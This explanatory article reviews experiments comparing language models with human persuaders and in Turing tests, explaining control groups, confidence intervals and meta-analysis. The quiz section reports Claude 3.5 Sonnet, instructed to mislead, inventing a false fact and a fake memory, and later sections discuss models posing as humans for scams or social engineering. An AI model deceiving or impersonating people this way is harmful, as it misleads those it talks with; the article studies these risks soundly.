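# Language models compared with people at persuasion and in Turing tests: what the experiments show

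## What is being claimed, and how is it measured?

A large language model is a computer program, trained on very large amounts of text, that writes replies to the text it receives. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Because a model can hold a text conversation, researchers can use it in place of a person and compare how the two do. Some experiments measure how far a conversation partner shifts somebody's opinion. Others, known as Turing tests, measure whether somebody who chats with a machine can tell that it is not a person.

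The claim from the persuasion experiments is that models shift people's opinions more than human persuaders do in text conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) make the strongest version of this claim in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They compared models with champion debaters, professional canvassers and others, and concluded that "frontier AI systems out-persuade expert humans in text-based conversation", where "frontier" means the most capable models of the day. The persuaders in these experiments typed, so the results don't directly apply to speech or face-to-face meetings. They were also strangers to the people they tried to persuade, and a friend or a family doctor might do better.

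The claim from the Turing tests is that people in short text chats pick a model as the human at least as often as they pick the real person, if the model is told to play a particular human character. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, reported this for three models. Judges picked one of them, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as the human in 73% of its games. The chats lasted up to five minutes, or fifteen in a later replication. "At least as often" covers two different outcomes, since judges may do no better than guessing or may pick the model more often than the person.

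The persuasion and Turing test findings come from separate experiments. None of the three models that passed the Turing test was among the persuaders in the 2026 persuasion study, and the instructions were very different. The persuasion study neither told people whether their partner was a person or a model nor asked them to guess, and the Turing tests did not measure opinions on policy. A model could be very persuasive while obviously being a machine, or pass for a person without changing anyone's mind, so evidence for one claim is not evidence for the other.

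How a model writes in these experiments depends on its prompt, the text researchers give it to tell it what to do. The model bases each reply on the prompt and the conversation so far. In the persuasion study, the prompt told the model to argue by supplying information. In the Turing tests, the successful models had a persona prompt, which told them to play, and write like, a young, rather introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Each result therefore describes a model used with a particular prompt, and the same model can do much worse with a different one.

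### Turning a change of mind into a number

In a persuasion experiment, a human or model (the persuader) tries to change a person's view (the persuadee's). The persuadee rates their agreement with a statement, such as a proposed government policy, from 0 to 100, then chats with the persuader and rates the statement again. Hackenburg and colleagues averaged three such ratings before the chat and three after, and their persuasive chats lasted a median of 14 minutes.

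It is tempting to take the change between the two ratings as the effect of the persuader. An invented example shows what goes wrong. Suppose several hundred people rate the statement "Cities should charge drivers to enter the centre", and their average agreement is 40. A computer then divides them at random into two groups, each of which also starts at 40. People in one group chat with a persuader who argues for the charge, and their average rises to 52. People in the other group chat about their holidays with a partner who makes no attempt to persuade them of anything, and their average rises to 41. The persuasive effect is the first rise minus the second:

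(52 − 40) − (41 − 40) = 12 − 1 = 11 percentage points

The group that chats about holidays is an active control, a comparison group that also has a conversation, but on a neutral topic. Its one-point rise estimates how much answers would have changed without any persuasion. People may answer a little differently the second time they see a question, or keep thinking about it while they chat. If the neutral group had risen to 50, only 2 of the 12 points could be credited to the persuader. An experimenter with no control group would have reported 12 points in either case.

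Talking to a chatbot may itself change people's opinions, which is a reason to have the control group chat too rather than simply wait. This was a particular concern in *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), a study of 4,088 Americans that tested discussions of policy proposals with models. Half of the topics concerned how chatbots should behave, and people learn something about chatbots from using one for ten minutes, whatever they talk about. The researchers therefore had a quarter of the participants talk to the same models about travel, so that the two groups differed in whether they discussed the proposals but not in whether they had used a chatbot.

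The control group matters less when the question is who persuades better. Suppose a third group in the invented experiment talks to human persuaders and rises from 40 to 47. If the neutral group ends at 41, the human effect is 6 points and the model's is 11. The gap of 5 points is the difference between the two persuaded groups' final scores, 52 and 47, so it would be the same whatever the neutral group had done. The ratio between the effects, however, changes with the neutral group's final score. At 41, the model is not quite twice as persuasive as the humans. If the neutral group had ended at 45 and the other scores were unchanged, the effects would be 7 points and 2, making the model three and a half times as persuasive.

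Published results are given both in points and as relative percentages. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared a chat with GPT-4o against a static message, a 200-word argument written by the same model that participants read once with no exchange. The chat was 2.94 points, or 41%, more persuasive. The figure in points is safer to compare across studies.

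An active control does not stop people from giving the answer they think the researchers want. Some of the 11 points could be politeness, since a person who has heard ten minutes of argument for a road charge can guess the hoped-for answer, while a person who has talked about holidays has no such clue. This problem affects the comparison between models and human persuaders less, because both groups have heard an argument for the same position.

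The 11 points are also the average distance people moved on the scale, not the percentage who changed sides. Everyone might have moved 11 points, or 22 people in every hundred might have moved 50 points while the rest didn't move.

Real groups never start at exactly the same average, so researchers do more than subtract. In their 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues used a regression, an equation that predicts each person's final rating from their starting rating, the issue, the number of earlier chats they had had and their group. The part of the prediction that depends on the group is the persuasive effect. It means the same thing as the 11 points above, with chance differences in starting ratings removed.

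### Why the numbers deserve some trust

The subtraction works only if the groups are alike before the experiment starts. If people could choose their own group, those who opted for a debate about road charges might be more open to changing their minds than those who preferred to talk about holidays, and the result would combine the persuader's effect with that difference. Random assignment leaves the choice to chance. J-PAL's *Why Randomize?* explains that, with a large enough sample, this makes the groups similar on average, even in traits that nobody can measure. The 2026 persuasion study assigned each persuadee on arrival to a model, a human persuader or the neutral chat, with the human persuaders already logged in and waiting.

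Even with random assignment, the groups can end up different if people who are hard to persuade drop out more often with one kind of persuader than with another. The 2025 study lost between about 1.7% and 3.5% of its participants after assignment, depending on the part of the study. To check whether this affected the findings, Hackenburg and colleagues redid the analysis as if everyone who left had kept their original opinion, and the main results held.

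Researchers can also produce misleading results, often without intending to. If they have asked several questions and can exclude careless participants in several ways, they can usually find some combination that gives an impressive result. Preregistration prevents most of this. *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* describes it as specifying the design and analysis in advance, posting that plan in a public repository before seeing the outcomes, and reporting every planned analysis. Both main studies preregistered their experiments. Readers can use preregistration as a rough way to sort results, because an analysis devised after seeing the data is weaker evidence than one the researchers had committed to.

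Even a well-run experiment would give a slightly different result with different participants. Researchers express this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval, a range around the estimate. If they repeated the experiment many times and calculated an interval each time, 95% of those intervals would contain the true value (Schubert, Steinhilber and colleagues, 2025, *Improving statistical reporting in psychology*). This does not mean that there is a 95% chance that the true value lies in the one interval a study reports. That misreading is very common. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies of how students, researchers and professionals interpret such statistics, and found errors of this sort in every group, including among people with substantial statistical training.

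For practical purposes, the values inside the interval fit the data better than the values outside it. If the invented effect of 11 points had an interval from 8 to 14, effects of zero and 20 would both fit the data badly. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that this holds only if all the assumptions behind the calculation are right. The interval accounts for chance, but not for a bad control group or for participants who differ from the general public.

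### Picking the human

The mathematician Alan Turing proposed the Turing test in 1950. In the test, a person called the interrogator judges whether a witness is a human or a machine. In the three-party version, the interrogator exchanges text messages with two witnesses at once, knowing that one is a person and the other a machine. Both witnesses try to come across as human, and at the end the interrogator must say which one is the person.

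The main result is the win rate, the share of games in which the interrogator picks the machine as the human. Random guessing would give a win rate of 50%, and a machine that interrogators always recognised would have a win rate of zero. Because there are only two witnesses to choose from, the win rate and the interrogators' accuracy add up to 100%.

Suppose, to take another invented case, that a machine wins 60 games out of 100. Its win rate is 60%, which is 10 points above guessing. The usual formula for a 95% confidence interval around a share p from n games is

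p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

and with p = 0.6 and n = 100 it gives 0.6 ± 0.096, or 50.4% to 69.6%. So the machine might be barely better than a coin flip, or might beat real people more than two times in three. Other formulas exist, and here the choice makes a difference. The Wilson method, which NIST's *Confidence intervals* recommends over the usual formula for nearly all sample sizes, gives 50.2% to 69.1%. An exact calculation from the binomial distribution, the mathematics of repeated coin flips, gives 49.7% to 69.7%, which just includes 50%. When the verdict depends on the formula, the honest reading is that 60 wins in 100 is borderline evidence that interrogators prefer the machine. With 600 wins in 1,000 games the win rate would be the same and the usual interval would shrink to about 57% to 63%, which settles the matter.

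All of these formulas assume that the games are independent. A hundred games played by ten interrogators would provide less information than a hundred independent games, since one poor judge could account for ten of the machine's wins. In Jones and Bergen's five-minute tests, each interrogator played four games against machines from four different groups, so nobody judged the same machine twice.

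A result close to 50% needs more careful interpretation than one far above it. If a machine wins 50 games out of 100, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 40% to 60%. This result best fits a machine that interrogators cannot tell from a person, but it is also compatible with one that they identify correctly 55% of the time, which would have a win rate of 45%. Greenland and colleagues describe treating a failure to find a difference as proof that there is none as a common error. Any machine would also score about 50% if the interrogators were not paying attention. As a manipulation check, Jones and Bergen had some interrogators face ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s that attentive judges should catch. They also tested whether the models' win rates were above 50%, a stronger result that inattention alone cannot produce.

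Both abilities could be misused. Scams and covert influence campaigns run through private messages have until now needed people to write the messages, and Hackenburg and colleagues point out that persuasive models could remove that limit. Jones and Bergen are more concerned that a model that passes as a person could help with social engineering, which means tricking people into handing over information, money or access. They call such systems "counterfeit people", a phrase borrowed from the philosopher Daniel Dennett.

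## What did the first comparisons of models with human persuaders find?

The early experiments comparing language models with human persuaders, in 2021 and 2022, used static messages. On average, the models were about as persuasive as people or slightly less so. Over the next two years, researchers began testing live conversations, in which models started to outperform people, though not in every condition. A team that pooled the available comparisons in 2025 still found an average difference close to zero.

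### Written messages

*LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with a total of 4,829 Americans. The researchers ran them in November and December 2022 with OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which are primitive by the standards of late 2026. Participants rated their support for a policy before and after reading one short message. Some read an argument by the model, and others read one by a member of the public recruited to write it. The control group read about something irrelevant, such as the history of skiing.

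The model's messages moved opinion on a public smoking ban by 3.6 points, and the human messages moved it by 3.4. On an assault weapons ban, a more polarised topic in the United States, the figures were 1.8 and 2.4. In a third experiment, on four more policies including a carbon tax and paid parental leave, the model's messages moved opinion by about 3 points. That experiment had no human messages, so the results from a third of the 4,829 participants can't be used to compare the model with people.

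The model's estimated advantage over the human writers was 0.3 points on the smoking ban (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 2.1) and −0.5 points on weapons (−1.7 to 0.7), where a negative number favours the humans. A large gap in points is therefore unlikely. But the effects themselves were small, so a 2-point advantage on smoking, which the interval allows, would have made the model more than one and a half times as persuasive as the humans. Bai and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. These favoured "no difference" over "some difference" by about 25 to 1 on smoking and 23 to 1 on weapons. Such ratios depend on how big a difference is assumed under "some difference", so the intervals are the safer guide.

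In the same two experiments, another group read a message that a person had chosen as the best of five written by the model. The chosen messages had an effect of 5.0 points on smoking and 2.4 points on weapons. Across both topics, this selection added about 0.9 points to the effect of the model alone, though the interval around that estimate just touches zero. A campaign in 2022 might therefore have gained more from having staff choose among a model's drafts than from replacing its writers with the model.

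Members of the public recruited online are a weak comparison group, though, because campaigns hire professionals. *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared messages from GPT-4 with messages from eight consultants at American political consulting firms. The researchers collected the data in late 2023 from 4,955 Americans, half of them Republicans and half Democrats. Each participant read three messages of just under 200 words, one each on vaccine mandates, deportations and whether US elections are rigged. A control group read nothing.

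The researchers also tested whether GPT-4 would persuade better if it posed as a supporter of the reader's own party, on the theory that people listen more readily to someone who seems to share their values. For some groups, they told it to adopt the language and beliefs of a partisan Democrat or Republican without naming the party. This made little difference. Averaged over the issues, the effect of messages from a fellow partisan differed from that of plain GPT-4's messages by 1.2 to 1.3 points, which chance could easily produce. Readers recognised the intended party only 46% of the time, so the imitation may have been poor.

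GPT-4's performance against the consultants depended on the politics of the message. In the role of a fellow partisan, it beat them by 6.7 points when arguing that elections are rigged, 4.9 when arguing for deportations and 5.9 when arguing against vaccine mandates. On the three opposite positions, which the American left tends to hold, no gap exceeded 1.6 points and all of them could be due to chance. The paper groups messages by whether they argue for or against a statement, so its overall figures mix left-leaning and right-leaning positions and obscure this pattern. Grouped by political side, the six differences average to a 5.8-point lead for GPT-4 on the right-leaning positions and a half-point lead for the consultants on the left-leaning ones.

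All eight consultants were Democrats, so they may have been bad at arguing for positions they opposed. Hackenburg and colleagues checked whether the consultants had put less effort into those messages and found them about as long as the rest, but length is a poor measure of conviction. The conditions may also have kept the consultants from doing their best, since professionals may be more used to slogans, speeches and debate rebuttals than to 200-word arguments, and may normally work in teams for weeks. There were also only three human messages for each position, so one weak message would make up a third of the human score. The left-leaning half of the experiment is more informative because the consultants were arguing for their own side, and there GPT-4 roughly matched them.

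### Ten-minute debates with GPT-4

Debaters can respond to each other's objections, which a static message doesn't allow. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 Americans take part in written debates against either GPT-4 or another participant. Each debate took ten minutes: four for opening arguments, three for rebuttals and three for conclusions. The topics were 30 social and political questions, such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. A computer assigned the sides, regardless of what the participants believed.

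The design was what researchers call 2 × 2 × 3, meaning that they varied three things at once and ran every combination:

- The opponent was a human or GPT-4.
- The opponent either did or did not receive some facts about the participant, namely gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.
- The topic was one on which people tend to hold weak, moderate or strong opinions.

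That makes 12 combinations, with 50 debates in each. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate, and the researchers checked whether the ratings had moved towards the opponent's side.

The headline result was that GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive than a human without it in 64.4% of the pairs that were not tied. Each pair compares one person who debated GPT-4 with one who debated a human, and GPT-4 was more persuasive if the first person ended up agreeing more with their opponent than the second did, allowing for where each started. Many pairs will tie because agreement was measured on a five-point scale.

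Salvi and colleagues also expressed the result as an increase of 81.2% in the odds of higher agreement. This is the same fact in another form. The odds of something are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, so a share of 64.4% gives

0.644 / 0.356 = 1.81

and odds of 1.81 to 1 are 81% higher than the even odds of 1 to 1 that two equally persuasive opponents would have. To go the other way, divide the odds by the odds plus one: 1.81 / 2.81 = 0.644.

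The 64% figure counts only pairs that were not tied. If 40% of pairs were tied (an invented figure), GPT-4 would come out ahead in 39% of all pairs and the human in 21%. The 64% is also not the share of opponents whose minds GPT-4 changed, and the 81% figure does not mean that GPT-4 moved opinion 81% further than people did.

The table compares each opponent with a human who had no personal data. The shares in the last column are calculated from the odds using the formula above.

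| Opponent | Change in odds of higher agreement | 95% confidence interval | Share of untied pairs won |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81% | +26% to +161% | 64% (56% to 72%) |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +22% | −16% to +77% | 55% (46% to 64%) |
| Human with personal data | −16% | −42% to +23% | 46% (37% to 55%) |

Without personal data, GPT-4 was not clearly better than a person. The experiment didn't rule out an advantage, though, since the interval runs from slightly worse than a human to nearly as good as the widely reported 64%. The difference between GPT-4 with and without personal data was only just significant (P = 0.04), so the evidence that the data helped is modest. Human debaters gained no detectable benefit from the same information, but they had to read and use it under a time limit.

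The advantage of GPT-4 with personal data was also less certain on topics where people already held strong opinions, with an estimate of +64% and an interval from −15% to +216%. Each topic group had only a third of the debates, so the added uncertainty may reflect the smaller numbers rather than any real resistance to persuasion.

A simpler analysis by the same researchers puts the advantage of GPT-4 with personal data at 0.36 of a step on the five-point scale, or 9 points on a scale from 0 to 100. This is much larger than the effects of written messages, but the two aren't comparable because participants in the debates had a side to argue. In every condition except GPT-4 with personal data, they moved on average towards the side they had just argued for. GPT-4 was therefore being compared with people who, on average, failed to win their opponents over. Salvi and colleagues had no group that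 talked about something neutral, so we cannot tell whether the human debaters had no influence or had some influence that the other person's own arguing outweighed.

The human debaters also had some handicaps. They received a fee whether or not they persuaded anyone, and many had to defend views they did not hold. This second handicap seems not to explain the result. When the researchers kept only the debates in which the opponent had been assigned a side they agreed with, GPT-4 with personal data still came out ahead, at +123%, though the interval ran from +6% to +367%. GPT-4 also did not win by writing more, since the researchers had told it to write only one or two sentences at each stage and the humans wrote longer texts.

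### Steering people through a quiz

In February 2025 another group of researchers gave human persuaders a financial incentive to succeed. They recruited 1,242 Americans for an online quiz of ten questions, each with two possible answers. Of these, 180 took the quiz alone. About 350 took it while chatting with Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and about 350 more while chatting with another participant, who acted as the persuader. Chats lasted two to three minutes per question. Everyone received £5, and the 50 most successful human persuaders earned a further £10.

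For each question, the persuader had private instructions to steer the quiz taker towards either the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers knew that the advice might not help them, and most got both helpful and misleading advice. One question was whether Charles Darwin's ship was called the Beagle. A human persuader who had to argue for the wrong answer wrote that Darwin sailed on the "terrier", named after the boat builder's favourite breed of dog. Claude wrote that the ship was HMS Endeavour and claimed to remember this from a history of science class.

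A quiz has an advantage over a policy debate because its questions have right answers. The researchers could measure compliance, the share of questions on which the quiz taker chose the answer the persuader was pushing, and also whether the advice left people better or worse informed.

| | Human persuader | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compliance, all questions | 59.9% | 67.5% |
| Compliance when steering towards the right answer | 85.1% | 88.6% |
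| Compliance when steering towards the wrong answer | 35.4% | 45.7% |
| Correct answers after truthful advice | 78.0% | 82.4% |
| Correct answers after deceptive advice | 62.4% | 55.1% |

People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right. Truthful advice from Claude therefore raised accuracy by 12 points and deceptive advice lowered it by 15, while for human persuaders the change was about 8 points in each direction. (Compliance with truthful advice is higher than accuracy because some questions were forecasts, such as whether the S&P 500 share index would be higher in two weeks. Persuaders had only the recent trend to go on, and the trend was sometimes wrong.)

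Claude's lead in compliance was 10.3 points for deceptive advice and 3.5 points for truthful advice. Most people already knew most of the answers, so truthful persuaders had little room to change their choices. The difference therefore doesn't show that models have a special talent for lying. When the researchers removed the 12 easiest questions, Claude's lead fell to 2.7 points for truthful advice, which chance could explain, and stayed at about 10 points for deceptive advice.

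The researchers also paid £10 each to the 50 most accurate quiz takers among those with a persuader and to the 25 most accurate among those without. Believing a false answer lowered a quiz taker's chance of a bonus, and Claude convinced quiz takers of false answers more often than human persuaders did. Because the number of bonuses was fixed, deception changed who received the money but not the total paid.

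The same researchers then ran a follow-up with 559 new participants, 374 of whom chatted with DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model. They recruited no new human persuaders, so they compared DeepSeek with those from February on the two kinds of question that both experiments shared. DeepSeek achieved 62.6% compliance and the humans 59.3%, a difference that chance could explain. Chance could also explain the difference for truthful advice, where the figures were 91.9% and 89.8%. DeepSeek did better with deceptive advice, at 34.7% against 28.2%. The researchers did not randomly assign people to DeepSeek or the human persuaders, so differences between the two groups of volunteers could account for some of these results. Compared with new participants who took the quiz alone, DeepSeek's advice raised accuracy by 8 points when truthful and lowered it by 17.5 points when deceptive. In a 2026 revision of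 their paper, the researchers concluded that the advantage of models over people depends on the model and on whether it is arguing for the truth.

Claude's advantage over human persuaders shrank during the quiz. Compliance with Claude was about 13 percentage points higher on the first question, but the gap narrowed by about a point per question, to roughly 4 points by the tenth. Human persuaders did as well at the end as at the beginning. Most of Claude's decline came on questions where it argued for the wrong answer, and people seemed to be learning to distrust it. After quiz takers had seen through one of Claude's deceptions and remained at least 80% confident of the right answer, their compliance fell from 73% to 61%. Seeing through a human persuader made almost no difference (60% before and 59% after).

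The researchers did not preregister these last analyses, but the results are still a reason for caution about all the other experiments in this section, in which participants met their persuader only once. A politician or salesperson caught lying has to deal with the same people again, as would a chatbot that people use every day.

### What the averages hide

Huang and Wang's (2023) meta-analysis, *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?*, combined the results of 121 randomised experiments with 53,977 participants and found that, overall, AI and human communicators were equally persuasive. AI was less effective at changing what people intended to do, but there was no significant difference for perceptions, attitudes or actual behaviour. The AI communicators included virtual assistants, robot journalists and AI doctors. The paper appeared in August 2023, less than a year after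 the release of ChatGPT, so it provides little evidence about large language models.

Huang and Wang also looked for features of a study that make the effect larger or smaller, including participants' age. According to a summary by City University of Hong Kong, people's advantage over AI in influencing perceptions and intentions was greater among participants aged 25 to 40 than in other age groups.

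*A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) covered studies up to May 2025 that directly compared a model's persuasion with a human's and reported enough statistics to calculate an effect. Seven of 112 papers qualified, providing 12 estimates from 17,422 participants. The estimates included Bai and colleagues' two comparisons with human writers, Salvi and colleagues' debates and the Claude quiz, but not the experiment with political consultants.

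The seven studies measured persuasion in different ways, on five-point scales, on a scale from 0 to 100 and as compliance rates. To combine them, Hölbling and colleagues converted each result to Hedges' g, which expresses a difference between two groups as a multiple of how much individuals within the groups vary:

g = J × (mean of the model group − mean of the human group) / s

Here s is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around their average, pooled across both groups. J is a correction for small samples, approximately 1 − 3/(4N − 9), where N is the total number of participants. Suppose people who chat with a model finish with an average agreement of 52, people who chat with a human finish at 47, and the standard deviation is 25. The 5-point difference is then 0.2 standard deviations. With 200 participants, J is 0.996, so g still rounds to 0.2. g is positive when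 the model did better and negative when the humans did.

The pooled result was g = 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. If the standard deviation is 25 points, the models led by half a point, with an interval from about 1.2 points behind the humans to 2.3 points ahead. Taken alone, this looks like good evidence that models and people are equally persuasive.

But the average combines results that were too different for it to be useful. Hölbling and colleagues estimated that chance could not explain 76% of the variation among the 12 results. Models really did do better relative to people in some settings than in others.

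What were the settings? Seven of the 12 estimates came from static messages, and five used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Two measured how effective people thought a message was, which is not the same as whether it changed their minds. Nearly half of all the participants, 8,411 of 17,422, came from a single paper, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025). It compared chatbots with actual campaign advertisements on television and online, and found them about equally persuasive. This is a sensible comparison for a campaign deciding how to spend its money, but it has no human persuader on the other side of the conversation. (The method of pooling gives large studies less weight than their size alone would suggest, so this paper did not supply half the answer.)

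That leaves three estimates in which both a model and a person held live conversations with participants: GPT-4 with personal data, GPT-4 without it, and Claude in the quiz. All three favour the model, two of them clearly. Averaging can hide a small set of results like this. For example, if three estimates were 0.3 and the other nine were −0.07, the simple average would be 0.02. Hölbling and colleagues saw a hint of this when they added the studies in order of date. The earliest studies tended to favour the humans, and the later ones moved the combined estimate to zero and then slightly above it.

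They also tested which features of a study affected its result. Taken one at a time, neither the model, nor the topic, nor whether people could reply had a detectable effect. Combined in a single equation, the three accounted for 82% of the real variation between studies. Static messages scored 0.49 lower than conversation, a very large gap, and GPT-4 scored higher than Claude.

However, the equation deserves little weight. It fits six numbers to only 12 results, and Hölbling and colleagues warn that it may be overfitted, meaning that it matches chance features of these particular studies. Oddly, it also implies that GPT-3 is more persuasive than GPT-4 when the other features are equal. For a chat with Claude in the category that includes quizzes, the equation's figures add up to 0.44 − 0.27 − 0.24 = −0.07, a slight advantage for people, but Claude was well ahead in the actual quiz.

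The simpler point about old models and one-way messages does not depend on the equation. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that many studies in the wider field tested a single family of models or an earlier generation, so they cannot show what current chatbots can do. The human comparisons were just as limited. None of the 12 estimates compared a model in live conversation with people who had a proven talent for persuasion, a comparison the 2026 persuasion study did make.

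## Can models out-persuade expert humans?

*This House Debates AI* covers 100 debates between Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta released in 2024, and 20 experienced human debaters. Five independent raters judged an anonymised version of each debate. The model won 51.2% of them, which is roughly even, and came sixth out of 21 on average score. But the raters were scoring the quality of the debating, and a debater can win without changing anyone's opinion of the motion.

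Hackenburg and colleagues measured opinions instead. Between October 2025 and May 2026 they ran three experiments on attitudes to public policy and one on donations. In Study 1 the models competed against ordinary members of the public, winners of a persuasion tournament and elite debaters. Most of the debaters came back for Study 2 after coaching, and professional canvassers took part in Study 3.

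### What happens in a session

Persuadees signed up through Prolific, a website that recruits people for research, and earned about £12 an hour. Each began by rating one of ten statements about UK policy. The topics included immigration, physician-assisted suicide, a social media ban for under-16s and a peace deal in which Ukraine gives up territory. Every statement included a drawback of the policy. For example, one proposed keeping the monarchy "even if it costs taxpayers and keeps an unelected head of state".

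Software then assigned the persuadee at random to a model, a human persuader or the active control, which was a chat with GPT-4o. Human persuaders had to be online at the same time as persuadees, so the researchers opened the experiment for a four-hour window each day. The two sides took strict turns. The persuadee could leave after the second turn. Otherwise, the chat ended after the tenth turn or when either side had been inactive for four minutes. The median chat with a persuader lasted six turns and 14 minutes. Afterwards the persuadee rated the statement again, and could return for sessions on other issues.

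The models were Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6 from Anthropic, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google and Grok 4.20 from xAI. They were instructed to argue by supplying information, the strategy that had worked best in the group's earlier research. Claude Opus 4.6 was consistently the most persuasive.

### The human competitors

The baseline was a UK-representative sample of 132 Prolific workers, whom the study calls random laypeople. They had no preparation, and the top tenth earned a £10 bonus.

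To find more talented amateurs, the researchers held a four-round elimination tournament over three weeks. The 1,154 entrants held 9,475 conversations with a separate pool of 2,634 persuadees, and the entrants with the highest estimated persuasive effect went through to the next round. The idea came from forecasting, where tournaments have identified "superforecasters" who consistently beat their peers. The researchers invited roughly the top tenth of entrants to Study 1, and 87 of these selected laypeople competed.

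The 56 elite debaters had competed for an average of 8.9 years, and all had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Four were world champions and 11 were continental champions. The debaters voted to argue the policy positions on which they expected to be most persuasive, and all the other human persuaders had to argue the same positions.

The 19 canvassers worked for a UK fundraising firm and had a median of about 10,000 career conversations behind them.

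| Persuaders | Hourly pay | Notice | Paid research | Practice chats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random laypeople | £12 | none | none | none |
| Selected laypeople | £24 | 4 days | none | about 13 |
| Elite debaters | £30 | 21 days | about 8 hours | about 5 |
| Coached debaters | £30 | about 6 weeks | about 16 hours | about 25 |
| Professional canvassers | £140 | 7 days | none | none |

The figures for coached debaters include what they had already done for Study 1, and their practice chats include the Study 1 conversations themselves.

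In every class except the random laypeople, the four most persuasive people won £1,000, £750, £500 and £250. Selected laypeople and debaters also earned a bonus for each chat of £15 multiplied by how persuasive they were relative to the models, so someone who matched the models would have earned £15 a chat. Selected laypeople averaged about £8 and debaters about £8.50, rising to about £10 after coaching.

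### The results

The models were more persuasive than every class of human. Ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Persuaders | Persuasive effect, in points | Models' lead, in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random laypeople | 4.7 (3.3 to 6.1) | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Selected laypeople | 7.2 (5.8 to 8.7) | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 (6.8 to 9.7) | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Coached debaters | 9.7 (7.7 to 11.8) | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |
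| Professional canvassers | 6.9 (5.4 to 8.5) | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |

The human effects are respectable. Even random laypeople moved opinion by nearly 5 points, and the tournament winners moved it 2.5 points more. Some of this difference may be due to the winners' higher pay, practice and few days' notice rather than to talent. The canvassers did no better than the tournament winners, but their experience was in raising money for charities, and here they had to argue about pensions and protest laws.

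A second analysis in the paper puts the models' lead over uncoached debaters at 6.0 points instead of 4.6, because it uses a different set of conversations with models. The table compares every class except the coached debaters with the models' average across all three studies, which is about 12.9 points. The uncoached debaters' 8.3 is 4.6 points below that. The second analysis compares them only with the models in Study 1, which scored around 14 points.

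The 6.0 is the better measure of how the debaters did, because persuadees in Study 1 were randomly assigned to a debater or a model. It is also the right baseline for judging the coaching, because the coached debaters' 4.1 likewise comes from a comparison within one study, Study 2. The gap therefore shrank from 6.0 to 4.1, a bigger improvement than the table suggests. The canvassers' 5.9 relies on the three-study average and might be somewhat different against the models in Study 3 alone. Hackenburg and colleagues also analysed each study separately and found no meaningful differences between them, so the choice of method affects the size of the lead but not which side leads.

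### Learning from the model that beat them

In games such as Go, people have improved by studying machines that play better than they do. To test whether this also happens in persuasion, the researchers invited the debaters back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The 43 who returned could chat with the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also reread their own conversations from Study 1, marked with how far each had moved the persuadee, and ask what the AI would have written at any point.

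The debaters' messages became 19% longer and contained more factual claims, but it is less clear whether the debaters became more persuasive. In a direct comparison, they improved by 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so the improvement could be due to chance. The gap between the debaters and the models shrank by 1.9 points, more than the debaters improved, so part of the narrowing probably came from the models doing slightly worse in Study 2 than in Study 1.

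Hackenburg and colleagues conclude from this that training people does not appear to close the gap. That is true of the training they tried, but eight hours is a short time to change habits built up over nine years of competition, and a longer course might do more. It would have to do much more, because even the top of the interval, 2.5 points, is less than half of the original gap. The debaters matched only a model that the researchers had slowed down and restricted to short messages.

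### Did any individual beat the models?

Because an average could hide a few exceptional persuaders, the researchers estimated a separate effect for each human persuader in Studies 1 and 2. This gave 318 estimates for 275 people, because the coached debaters each had one from before the coaching and one from after. The highest estimate, 9.9 points, was for a coached debater and was below the models' average of 13.9 points in those two studies.

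The strength of this evidence depends on how the researchers estimated each person's score. A random layperson held about eight conversations on average and an uncoached debater about 18, so a few unusually stubborn or agreeable persuadees could distort anyone's score. To reduce this problem, the researchers pulled each person's estimate towards the average for their class. This makes the estimates more accurate overall, but it also makes outliers less likely to appear.

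They then repeated the analysis without that adjustment. Three of the 318 estimates were significantly above the models' average at the 5% level. If all 318 people had been exactly as persuasive as the models, about 16 would have reached that level by chance. There is therefore no evidence that any of them was more persuasive than the models, although with so few conversations per person the experiment could easily have missed someone who was. The researchers also calculated that a new recruit from any of these classes would have less than one chance in a thousand of beating the models. That figure assumes that persuasive ability follows a bell curve within each class, so it can't rule out a rare exception.

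The models led on all ten issues, by between 3.0 and 9.6 points. Their lead was also statistically significant in 46 of 49 overlapping groups of persuadees, defined by demographic, political and psychological traits. It was largest among people who disagreed with the policy to begin with. The lead was 8.7 points for somebody whose initial agreement was at the 25th percentile (lower than that of three quarters of participants) and 3.7 points for somebody at the 75th. People who already agree have less room to move up the scale, which may explain much of that difference. The lead was also a little smaller among people who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0 among those who knew less.

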